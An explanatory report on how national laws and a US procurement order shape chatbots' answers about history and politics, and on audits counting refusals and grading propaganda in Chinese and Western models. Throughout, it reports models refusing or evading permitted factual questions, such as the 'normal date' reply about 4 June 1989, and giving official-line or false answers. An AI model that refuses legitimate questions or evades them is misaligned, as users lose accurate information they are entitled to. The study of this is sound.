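In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an injunction against xAI over Grok's false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the chatbot's post as the company's own statement. This was a civil case about a group's reputation, where the standard for responsibility is lower than in a criminal trial.

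Developers in Europe also restrict historical material for reasons other than denial laws. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared the training text for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde used blacklists to exclude websites linked to propaganda, many of them banned in the EU, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topic clusters and removed every cluster whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which eliminated about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

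The method selects documents by topic, not accuracy, so it probably also removed good history and independent Russian journalism. The model could still learn about the same events from its Ukrainian, Latvian or English text, but a user who asked about them in Russian might get a poorer answer.

### Denying a crime and stating one

Laws against denying a documented crime affect chatbots very differently from laws against stating that one happened. A German model can legally describe the gas chambers, give the number of victims, and explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong. A Russian model that describes Bucha as accurately exposes its developer to prosecution. Making a model more accurate therefore helps its developer comply with German law but can increase the legal risk in Russia.

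A law's wording does not always show whether it protects historical fact or the government's account of history. Russia's article on Nazism refers to the Nuremberg verdict, as the French law does, and the bill's sponsors pointed out that many European countries had similar laws. Its ban on "deliberately false information" about the Soviet Union also sounds like a rule in favour of accuracy. The important difference is what the courts accept as true, and whether a defendant can win by producing evidence against the government's account.

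Free-speech critics object to both kinds of law because each lets the state punish people for what they say about history. The UN Human Rights Committee agreed in 2011, concluding that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. Russia's use of European precedents gives the critics a practical argument too, since a government can copy the form of a denial law to enforce its own version of history. In the United States, the First Amendment generally protects even Holocaust denial.

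Germany's Constitutional Court answered part of this objection in 1994. It held that Holocaust denial is a factual claim that overwhelming evidence has proved false, and that freedom of opinion does not protect such claims. This is a good argument for banning Holocaust denial, but it becomes weaker as a law extends to events whose facts or legal classification people still dispute. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's freedom of expression by convicting him for denying that the mass killing of Armenians in 1915 was genocide.

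Chatbots may also refuse too many questions. A company that fears prosecution may find it cheaper to block questions about gas chambers than to make sure every answer is right. The law would then keep users from getting accurate information that it permits.

### India and Turkey

In India, publishing a map of the country that differs from the official Survey of India maps can lead to six months in prison under a 1961 law, since amended. The official maps show all of Jammu and Kashmir as Indian, including the parts that Pakistan and China control. Under the same law, questioning India's frontiers in a way that threatens the country's safety or security carries a prison term of up to three years. A chatbot could break the map rule by drawing the border along the actual line of control, but explaining in writing that three countries hold parts of the region seems much less risky.

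India briefly tried to require government approval for some AI models. In February 2024 Google's Gemini gave an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister accused the company of breaking Indian law. On 1 March the IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the minister said the advisory was for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still required companies to label such models as possibly unreliable and prevent unlawful content. The advisory was not a statute, but a platform that ignores its legal duties can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

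In July 2025 the chatbot Grok produced vulgar insults in Turkish about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The Ankara prosecutor opened an investigation, and a court ordered about 50 posts blocked, but not Grok itself. In Turkey, insulting the president carries one to four years in prison, and a separate law protects Atatürk's memory.

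The posts were abuse rather than historical claims, but Turkish law can also restrict what people say about history. Article 301 of the penal code prohibits insulting the Turkish nation. In 2005 prosecutors used it against the novelist Orhan Pamuk, who had told a Swiss newspaper that a million Armenians were killed in Turkey. A court dropped the case the following year. A chatbot's answers about the events of 1915 could therefore have carried opposite legal risks in Switzerland and Turkey at that time.

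### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies only to the large language models that federal agencies buy, so companies can still sell other models to the public. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers.

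The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

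The two principles can conflict when a model answers questions about American history. The order's description of DEI includes the concept of systemic racism. Suppose a federal employee asks a model why black families own less property than white families. An accurate answer might mention that federal agencies once marked black neighbourhoods as poor risks for mortgage lending, a practice known as redlining. One official could consider this historically accurate, and another could consider it an ideological judgment. The order does not name an independent party to settle such a dispute.

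The White House budget office's guidance, memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, relies mainly on documentation. A vendor must give the agency its acceptable use policy, a description of the model and its data, material that helps employees use the model, and a way for them to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more detail about training and bias tests. Under the order itself, vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing things like the system prompt (a service's hidden instructions to its model), and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. Unlike the Chinese standard, neither document sets a pass mark for a fixed set of political questions.

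If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The terms could also affect other customers, because a vendor might change the model it sells to everyone to avoid maintaining two versions, much as a Chinese developer might use its mainland model abroad.

A June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework for the government to review advanced models before release, according to Mintz's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026). The order is not part of the procurement rules on neutrality.

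### Comparing the rules

| Rules | Who must comply | What they demand | Approval before release | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: AI law | Developers seeking sovereign or national status | Affirm official values | Only to obtain the status | Loss of state support and some customers |
| Russia: speech offences | People and, for some offences, companies | Suppress certain statements about the army and the Soviet past | No | Fines or prison |
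| Germany and France: denial laws | Anyone speaking publicly | Suppress denial of Nazi crimes | No | Up to five years in prison in Germany, one in France |
| India: map law and AI advisory | Map publishers and online platforms | Affirm official borders; label unreliable models | No, after two weeks in March 2024 | Up to six months in prison for maps; possible loss of platforms' immunity |
| Turkey: insult laws | People who publish insults; platforms under blocking orders | Suppress insults | No | Prison; blocked content |
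| United States: procurement order | Vendors to federal agencies | Stay accurate and neutral | No | End of contract and removal costs |

Refusing to answer usually satisfies a rule that bans certain content, but not one that requires a model to give the official answer. A Russian developer could therefore have avoided trouble over the war by blocking questions about it. If the new test includes such questions and marks refusals as failures, the developer will have a reason to train its model to give the official answer instead. China's rules already include both kinds of requirement.

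The size of a fine is a poor guide to how much a rule affects a model. A fine of 500,000 roubles is trivial for a bank like Sber. The risk that an employee could go to prison, or that the company could lose government customers, matters far more, even if no prosecutor has ever brought a case over a chatbot's answer.

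## Audits that count refusals

The simplest way to measure how a model handles censored history is to ask it many questions and count how often it declines to answer. Software can count the refusals, so an audit can cover thousands of responses with little labor. Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton universities, published a detailed count of refusals on Chinese political subjects in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026.

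### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu took their topics from three sources: events that the Chinese government censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Each question begins "Please tell me about" and names a person, event, organisation or law. The topics include Tank Man, the 1959 Tibetan uprising and the Cultural Revolution, as well as much smaller matters, such as a 2011 boycott of the film *Kung Fu Panda 2*.

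The researchers tested four Chinese models: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. They compared these with five American ones: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2, and an "uncensored" variant of Llama 2. Each conversation contained all 145 questions in random order, and most models completed 100 conversations, which gave 14,500 responses per model at a given setting.

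One audit searched for refusal phrases only in responses of up to 100 characters, and its results agreed with human and model judgements more than 90 percent of the time. The limit avoids counting answers that open with an apology and then give the facts, but it misses long refusals, such as a lecture on why the subject is unsuitable.

### Refusals, short answers and errors

These results are for questions in Chinese. A range means that Pan and Xu ran the model at more than one temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

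| Model | Refusals | Average characters per answer, without refusals | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2% | 337 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | 36.5% | 386–425 | 21.5–22.6% |
| Ernie Bot | 31.7–32.0% | 244–251 | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM | 9.9% | 447 | 8.6% |
| Llama 2 uncensored | 2.8% | 328 | Not graded |
| GPT-4 | 1.6–2.4% | 382–390 | 10.0–10.7% |
| Llama 2 | 1.3% | 318 | Not graded |
| GPT-4o | 0–0.1% | 965–998 | 7.8–8.0% |
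| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 513–518 | 6.2–7.1% |

ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, still refused more than three times as often as any American model. The American models' low refusal rates may be partly noise, since the highest is from the Llama 2 variant that is supposed to refuse least.

Refusals depended heavily on the subject. BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements, a group that includes the 1989 protests, followed by ethnic issues such as Xinjiang and Tibet. It rarely refused questions about "tragic historical events", a group that includes the Great Leap Forward, the famine that followed it and the Cultural Revolution. The other Chinese models showed a similar pattern, so their refusals did not extend to all dark periods of Chinese history. The Communist Party has published its own account of the Cultural Revolution, which a model can repeat.

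The evidence that Chinese models give shorter answers is weaker than it first appears. Because refusals are short and pull down a model's average, Pan and Xu recalculated the lengths without them. The Chinese models then average about 360 characters and the American ones about 505. Without GPT-4o, which is unusually wordy, the American average falls to about 390. DeepSeek's answers were slightly longer than GPT-4's.

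A better comparison is between the same model's answers on different subjects. DeepSeek's answers were about 590 characters long on 30 less sensitive questions and about 405 on the full set, or roughly 30 percent shorter. GPT-4o's answers were about 12 percent shorter on the full set. This suggests that DeepSeek gives less detail on sensitive subjects even when it does answer.

Inaccuracy also varied among the Chinese models. Ernie Bot and DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate responses about twice as often as the GPT models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM had rates similar to GPT's. BaiChuan had fewer chances to be wrong, because it answered only 40 percent of the questions. The percentages seem to include refusals in the total. If so, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan did give were completely inaccurate. Some of the models' inaccurate responses disputed the premise of the question. When asked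 about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that there was "no official information in China" that he was one.

### From a gap to an explanation

Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese companies restrict their models to comply with government rules. They test this by looking for results that other explanations would not predict.

The researchers first consider training data as an explanation for the refusals. Chinese models may have learned from more Chinese text, from which censors had already removed a lot. If this alone explained the refusals, they should depend mainly on the language of the question. To test this, the researchers also asked every model except Ernie Bot the same questions in English. These models all refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American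 models.

Pan and Xu then consider general differences between the Chinese and American industries, such as users' preferences, money and technical skill. These should affect harmless questions as well as sensitive ones. For 30 of the 145 questions, including ones about Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the law against domestic violence, the Chinese authorities allow public discussion or publicise their own account. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often, and the gap with American models narrowed. Pan and Xu conclude that training data, markets and technical limits cannot fully account for the gap, and that deliberate compliance remains a plausible explanation.

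The 30 questions are good evidence against a general lack of skill, because a model that can describe the former premier Wen Jiabao should be able to write something about Wei Jingsheng. They are much weaker evidence against the training-data explanation. Pan and Xu chose the questions by their own judgement and then checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information on them. Chinese text on these subjects is therefore plentiful, so a model that had learned from censored text, with no further restrictions, would also do better on them.

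The comparison between languages also has problems. A model can use what it learned in one language when it answers in another, so gaps in Chinese training text can affect its English answers too. The two versions of a question also differ in tone. In Pan and Xu's list, the English question about 1989 refers to the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre", while the Chinese one uses the milder "June Fourth incident". The "Great Chinese Famine" becomes the "three years of difficulty". The blunter English wording may have caused extra refusals, which would make the effect of language look smaller than it is.

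Still, a lack of information alone is unlikely to explain why a model answers 60 percent of questions with an apology. Models often give false answers when they lack information about a subject, and Tiananmen is one of the best documented subjects on the list.

Even if we could rule out training data as the cause, we would not know that regulation caused the refusals. Pan and Xu state that their study is observational and does not establish a causal link. They compared models that already existed, and the companies that made them differ in many ways besides the law that governs them.

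One comparison spans a change in the law, but it includes only one Chinese model from before the change. That model, a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, refused 10 percent of questions. The Chinese models from after that date refused between 32 percent (Ernie Bot) and 60 percent (BaiChuan), while the American models' refusal rates hardly changed. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness. Differences between companies could also easily produce the gap of 22 percentage points between ChatGLM and Ernie Bot, even if the Measures had no effect, since BaiChuan and Ernie Bot were 28 points apart under the same rules.

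The age of the models limits how well the results apply today. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, before the standards committee set a limit on wrongful refusals in February 2024. DeepSeek is the only later one, and Pan and Xu do not give its version. BaiChuan's 60 percent comes from an early chatbot, so it can't be used to describe Chinese models in 2026.

### Political figures in six languages

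Noels and colleagues, at Ghent University, asked 14 models about people instead of events. Each request was "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and other public figures. They used the six official languages of the United Nations, skipping any that a model did not support. Each person has a Wikipedia article in all six languages, so the models had a fair chance of knowing them. Another model compared each response with the person's Wikipedia page and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal.

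Only 3.3 percent of the 156,486 responses were refusals, but they were concentrated in a few places. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when the question was in Russian, and they refused questions about people born in Russia more often than questions about anyone else. Both sometimes gave the same canned reply to different questions, which suggests a filter. Russia's AI law came later. Older laws against discrediting the army and spreading false information about it could be a cause, but the study does not show this.

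Two of the three Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused questions about people born in China more often than questions about people from elsewhere. The third, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, did not. It seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, but its answers often left out accusations or achievements that most other models mentioned. However, the Chinese sample has only 57 people.

Google's Gemini refused most often when asked about people born in the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues label this run "Gemini (UI)", but they ran it through the programming interface with the default filters on, not through the app. Gemini refused less with most filters off, though their list of models gives a different version for each run. Still, the error messages indicate that the filters were a major cause. None of the American rules described earlier required Google to block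 questions about politicians, so the company probably had its own reasons, such as avoiding complaints of bias.

Some of the differences between languages have no obvious link to censorship. DeepSeek, Qwen and the French model Mistral all refused most often in Arabic. The Ghent researchers counted some responses as refusals because the model wrote that it did not know the person, and the models' weaker Arabic may have made such responses more common.

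### Tracking refusals from month to month

Companies can change a model or its filters without notice, so a single audit may soon be out of date. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AI Watchman that repeats the same test about every two weeks and publishes the results.

Each request in the test is "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a Wikipedia page, so, unusually, the model does not have to know anything about the topic. The 3,121 pages cover 421 topics. Most of the topics come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 come from research on censorship of the Chinese internet. The system sends the pages to DeepSeek in English and in a Chinese machine translation, and to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in English. Because the request already contains the facts, a gap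 in the training data can't explain a refusal. This largely avoids the main problem with Pan and Xu's argument, although copying out an article is a different task from answering a question.

In 2025 DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of all English pages and 2.7 percent of Chinese ones. On the sensitive Chinese topics it refused 31.4 percent in English and 30.5 percent in Chinese, compared with 4.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 percent for GPT-5. Many of DeepSeek's refusals were the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter. The refusals were also consistent across dates. DeepSeek refused only 7 English pages and 3 Chinese ones on some dates but not others, compared with 173 pages for GPT-4.1.

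GPT-4.1 had the highest overall refusal rate, at 3.9 percent, but most of its refusals cited the page's length. The researchers shortened long pages and tried again, and some still failed. They doubt that length explains the refusals, because GPT-4.1 refused a page about the persecution of Uyghurs but repeated longer pages in more than 380 cases.

The repeated tests also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. Each topic has only about ten pages, so this is roughly four more refusals. GPT-5 did not show the same change. Dai and colleagues mention the war in Gaza as a possible reason for a change of policy, but they have no direct evidence that the policy changed.

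Their follow-up on abortion shows that testing each page once can miss a refusal that happens most of the time. After a rise in refusals in September, they sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests.

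Maintaining such a system takes labour as well as money. It recognises refusals by their wording, and when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1 the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases. The old list would have missed many refusals and made GPT-5 look more open than it was. Running the tests weekly on DeepSeek and both OpenAI models would cost about $11,000 to $14,000 a year, and repeating every request to get error margins could multiply this by a hundred. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, also describe long-term monitoring as expensive and complex, but consider it necessary because models change and increasingly affect political debate.

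### Criticism of governments

A newer count, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), concerns criticism of present-day governments rather than history, but it is a useful check on the idea that only Chinese models refuse along political lines. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, researchers asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The requests covered five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and five that do not, including Japan and the United States.

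The models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. DeepSeek's V3.2 refused 35 and 7 percent, respectively, and its R1 refused 30 and 4 percent. Several American models had gaps at least as large. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 and 16 percent, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 and 0 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast never refused.

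All the requests were in English and came from Australia, so the laws of Thailand or China did not apply to the user. The Oversight Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. Developers may have trained them to avoid putting protesters at risk, or the models may have learned from text written under restrictive laws. Such a gap does not by itself show that a developer is obeying its own government.

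### Why DeepSeek's refusal rates differ so widely

Reported refusal rates for DeepSeek range from below 3 percent to above 35 percent. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), another large audit, tested 15 models in 13 languages with sensitive questions and statements covering politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and dangerous requests. This audit and the one by Dai and colleagues tested the same version of DeepSeek, V3-0324, through the company's own programming interface.

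| Source | Request | What counted | DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 145 questions on Chinese politics, in Chinese | Short responses with a refusal phrase | 36.5% |
| Dai and colleagues | Repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages | Error messages and refusal phrases | 2.5% in English, 2.7% in Chinese |
| Dai and colleagues | Repeat only the pages on sensitive Chinese topics | Error messages and refusal phrases | 31.4% in English, 30.5% in Chinese |
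| Lipphardt and colleagues | Respond to sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages | Complete refusals | 3.5% |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | Respond to the same questions and statements | Evasions, objections, heavy disclaimers and false information | 26.8% |

The choice of questions probably matters most. Suppose 5 percent of the questions in an audit concern censored Chinese subjects, and a model refuses 31 percent of those but only 1 percent of the rest. Its overall refusal rate is 0.05 × 31 + 0.95 × 1, or 2.5 percent. It would be 31 percent in an audit of only the sensitive questions. Both figures are correct, but the lower one mostly reflects how many harmless questions the audit included. The type of request matters too. DeepSeek's models almost never refused when the Oversight Board asked whether to support a government, even though they often refused to write flyers against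 one.

The definition of a refusal can have just as large an effect. Lipphardt and colleagues get 3.5 or 26.8 percent from the same set of DeepSeek responses, depending on whether they count refusals or "soft moderation". The second category is very broad. It includes replies that disagree with a user who calls gay people a burden on society, because the model has not gone along with the user. The results also depend on the grader. Across all models, the classifier they built labeled 54 percent of responses as soft moderation, while two commercial models labeled about 16 percent that way. The 26.8 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of political questions that DeepSeek avoids.

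The route of access affects which refusals a researcher can see. DeepSeek's own programming interface returns error messages about risky content, but the Oversight Board got no such messages when it reached DeepSeek's models through other companies' cloud services with the safety filters off. In Lipphardt and colleagues' tests, the route made little difference to complete refusals, which were 3.5 percent through the interface and 4 percent from a downloaded copy. Soft moderation was higher through the interface, at 26.8 percent compared with 23.2 percent from the downloaded copy, although the paper's abstract reports the reverse. None of these audits tested the app that most people use. The news report *China’s AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes Pan and Xu's work as a comparison of chatbots, but they used programming interfaces. Their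 refusal rate also does not cover cases in which Ernie Bot ended and erased a whole conversation, as it did in their manual tests.

The language of the request has a less consistent effect on refusals. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, Dai and colleagues found almost no difference between Chinese and English, and Noels and colleagues found that DeepSeek refused most in Arabic. These results can all be right, because the studies used different requests and model versions. Summaries of the studies can add further discrepancies. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives the refusal rates of Pan and Xu's Chinese models as 30 to 60 percent, which leaves out ChatGLM's rate of 10 percent.

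The name "DeepSeek" also covers several models. The Ghent researchers tested V2.5, the Oversight Board tested V3.2 and a version of R1, and Pan and Xu do not specify theirs. A model can change a lot between versions without becoming more informative. In February 2025, Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan, and it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, but not in Russian. In April it responded, but with a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Their system does not count this as a refusal, so DeepSeek's refusal rate on this page fell to zero even though it still did not provide the article.

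## Audits that grade what the answers say

Asked about the date of the Tiananmen killings, Alibaba's model Qwen 3.5 answered, "June 4, 1989, is a normal date in the calendar." The French writer Mendès France (2026) recorded this answer in October 2026 in *Europe, we have a problem*. The answer isn't false, but it leaves out the killings, and software that counts refusals would treat it as an ordinary answer.

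Refusal counts such as Pan and Xu's also miss answers that repeat the official line, which can be long and fluent. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots to compare "Chinese-style democracy" with Western systems. All three praised China's "whole-process people's democracy" as superior, and rephrasing questions on such subjects produced almost identical replies. Chinese rules encourage such answers, because the national standard requires a bank of questions that a model must not refuse.

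The Chinese Communist Party calls its broader approach "guiding public opinion". The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, traces the term to the aftermath of the 1989 massacre and describes removing information as only one of several tactics. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence, also distinguishes shaping content from blocking it. Measuring this kind of influence requires reading the answers and grading them.

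### How a graded audit works

An auditor collects questions, puts them to the models and writes a rubric, a set of rules for judging the answers. Human raters or a model judge then apply the rubric, and the auditor combines their grades into a score. The blog post *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* uses a simple version of this method. It generates questions from a downloaded copy of Wikipedia, then gives a model judge the subject, question and answer, with instructions to look for faults such as missing key information.

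A rubric for the 4 June question might give one point each for stating that troops opened fire, that many people died and that the number of dead remains unknown. Qwen's "normal date" answer would get no points. An answer that "troops cleared the square" is harder to grade, because one rater might accept it as a reference to the shooting and another might not. Auditors can check for this problem by having several raters grade the same answers and measuring how often they agree.

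### Vals AI's scale of "pro-China lean"

In October 2026, Vals AI, an American company that tests AI models, published one of the broadest graded audits. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes the audit's hundreds of open-ended questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, some about facts and others asking for opinions or moral judgements. The company asked the questions in English, Russian, Spanish and both Simplified and Traditional Chinese.

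Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and mixed answers score zero. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or favours government authority on a moral question.

The Chinese models differ widely. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer to "does china violate human rights?" with "Yes. Human rights violations by the Chinese government are extensively documented". The main chart lists 25 models, apparently from most to least pro-China. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek's older R1 and Qwen3.8 Max, are first and second, and the American model Grok 4.7 is last. Another Chinese model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, is fourteenth, below three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 is seventh, above four of the ten Chinese models.

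A reader of the chart can choose whether refusals score 0, score +1 or drop out of the calculation. The choice can matter a great deal. If the score is a simple average, two imaginary models that each get ten questions would have these results:

| Answers | Refusals score 0 | Refusals score +1 | Refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pro-China, 1 critical, 5 refusals | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 pro-China, 3 critical, 1 mixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

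When refusals are scored as zero, the models look identical, although one declines half the questions. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse but often endorse official positions.

Most models, including American ones, answered more favourably to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The difference was much larger for Chinese models. Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, also produced slightly more pro-China answers than Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports larger differences for R1, with the most propaganda in Simplified Chinese, less in Traditional Chinese and almost none in English.

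How much language matters also depends on the subject. Lim and Röttger (2026) tested models with 36,000 requests for writing help on 60 political issues. On issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the language of the request affected a model's bias more than its country of origin did. On American government and foreign policy, country of origin was the better predictor.

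Ozerov suspected that models treat the language of a question as a clue about who is asking. Vals AI tested this by telling models, in an added instruction, that a company in a particular country was using them. A model's level of bias could change with the company's location. Chinese models generally became less pro-China when the company was in the United States, and some models became more pro-China when it was in mainland China.

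When Vals AI ran Chinese models in two agent harnesses, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, refusals and official-line answers both typically became less common, though the reason is unclear. Forcing models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and made the models much more likely to reason about which answer the tester expected.

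### Aleph Alpha's 967 questions

The German AI company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news article, the company chose 967 questions by hand on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Its grading system sorted the answers into balanced explanations, statements of the Chinese Communist Party's position, evasions and refusals.

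Six Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17 and 41 percent of the 967 questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 70 percent and the French model Mistral Small for 92 percent. The Chinese models' answers to general questions unrelated to China were mostly balanced, but some included official positions. CEIAS has also studied this kind of spillover.

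A model can score low because it refuses questions or because its answers are one-sided. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions, so most of its failures were refusals rather than propaganda. This agrees with Vals AI's finding that DeepSeek refuses more than its Chinese competitors. Claude and Mistral, neither of which is Chinese, scored 22 percentage points apart, so an unbalanced answer isn't necessarily a sign of Chinese influence. Claude might have refused some questions or given one-sided answers critical of China.

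### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones in 2025. The tests included 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

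The percentages behind "four times as many" are low, so DeepSeek does not repeat propaganda most of the time. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives DeepSeek V3.1's rates as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. If these are shares of 190 answers, V3.1 gave about ten misleading answers in English and a typical American model gave four to six. Chance could explain much of that small difference. The gap in Chinese, about 23 answers to four to six, is much more convincing.

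CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the official-line answers came from the weights and not from a service filter.

In December 2025 CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI measured the model's "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when asked about them. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7 percent in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its questions and its list of talking points, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, and Kimi's 26 percent does not show that it repeats propaganda twice as often as V3.1.

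Two of CAISI's 2026 evaluations of Chinese models left out the test of political narratives. In April, CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro only on its cost and its abilities in fields such as mathematics and software engineering. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, added tests of security and of safeguards against misuse. The omission of political narratives is surprising because CAISI's assigned tasks include assessing "malign foreign influence" from foreign AI. It also means that these evaluations can't confirm or contradict Aleph Alpha's results for V4 Pro.

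### Current models on Tiananmen

Recent tests of Chinese models on Tiananmen have found evasion as well as refusal. Qwen gave the "normal date" answer, and CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes it as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". DeepSeek's R1 apologised and declined to answer in 2025. V4 Pro probably responds similarly, given its high refusal rate in Aleph Alpha's test, though Jarvis AI does not give a separate figure for Tiananmen.

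Mendès France collected 4,409 answers on sensitive Chinese subjects in French, English and Chinese. Qwen 3.5 refused to answer or recited Beijing's position two-thirds of the time, and did so more often in English (77 percent) than in French (44 percent).

Some European models had problems as well. Mistral Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute for the anniversary of 4 June, and sometimes cited Chinese law. These were requests for political writing rather than facts, so the refusals don't show that it would refuse to say what happened. Amália, a model funded by the Portuguese state, answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions about the Xinjiang camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the 1989 shootings. EuroLLM, the model it is based on, never did. The total doesn't show how many of Amália's 26 "no" answers were about 1989.

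A single answer is weak evidence about a family of models. GLM-5.3 Flash gave a direct answer about human rights, but when Mendès France tested a GLM model through Mistral's programming interface, 64 percent of the model's answers in Chinese and 47 percent of those in English were propaganda or refusals.

### What counts as a good answer

The three organisations measured different things, and the Tiananmen question makes the differences clear. This is how each would probably grade four possible responses, judging by its stated method:

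| Response about 4 June 1989 | Vals AI | Aleph Alpha | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 0, +1 or excluded | Not balanced | No talking point |
| "A normal date in the calendar" | Mixed or a non-answer | Not balanced | No talking point |
| "The government ended political turmoil and restored order" | Pro-China | Not balanced | One or more talking points |
| "Troops shot protesters and many people died" | Critical | Balanced | No talking point |

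Unless CAISI scores refusals separately, a model that refuses every question could get the same perfect score as one that answers them all accurately. This may help explain why Chinese models look much worse in Aleph Alpha's benchmark than in CAISI's. Aleph Alpha counts refusals and evasions as failures, and its 967 questions may also be more provocative than CAISI's.

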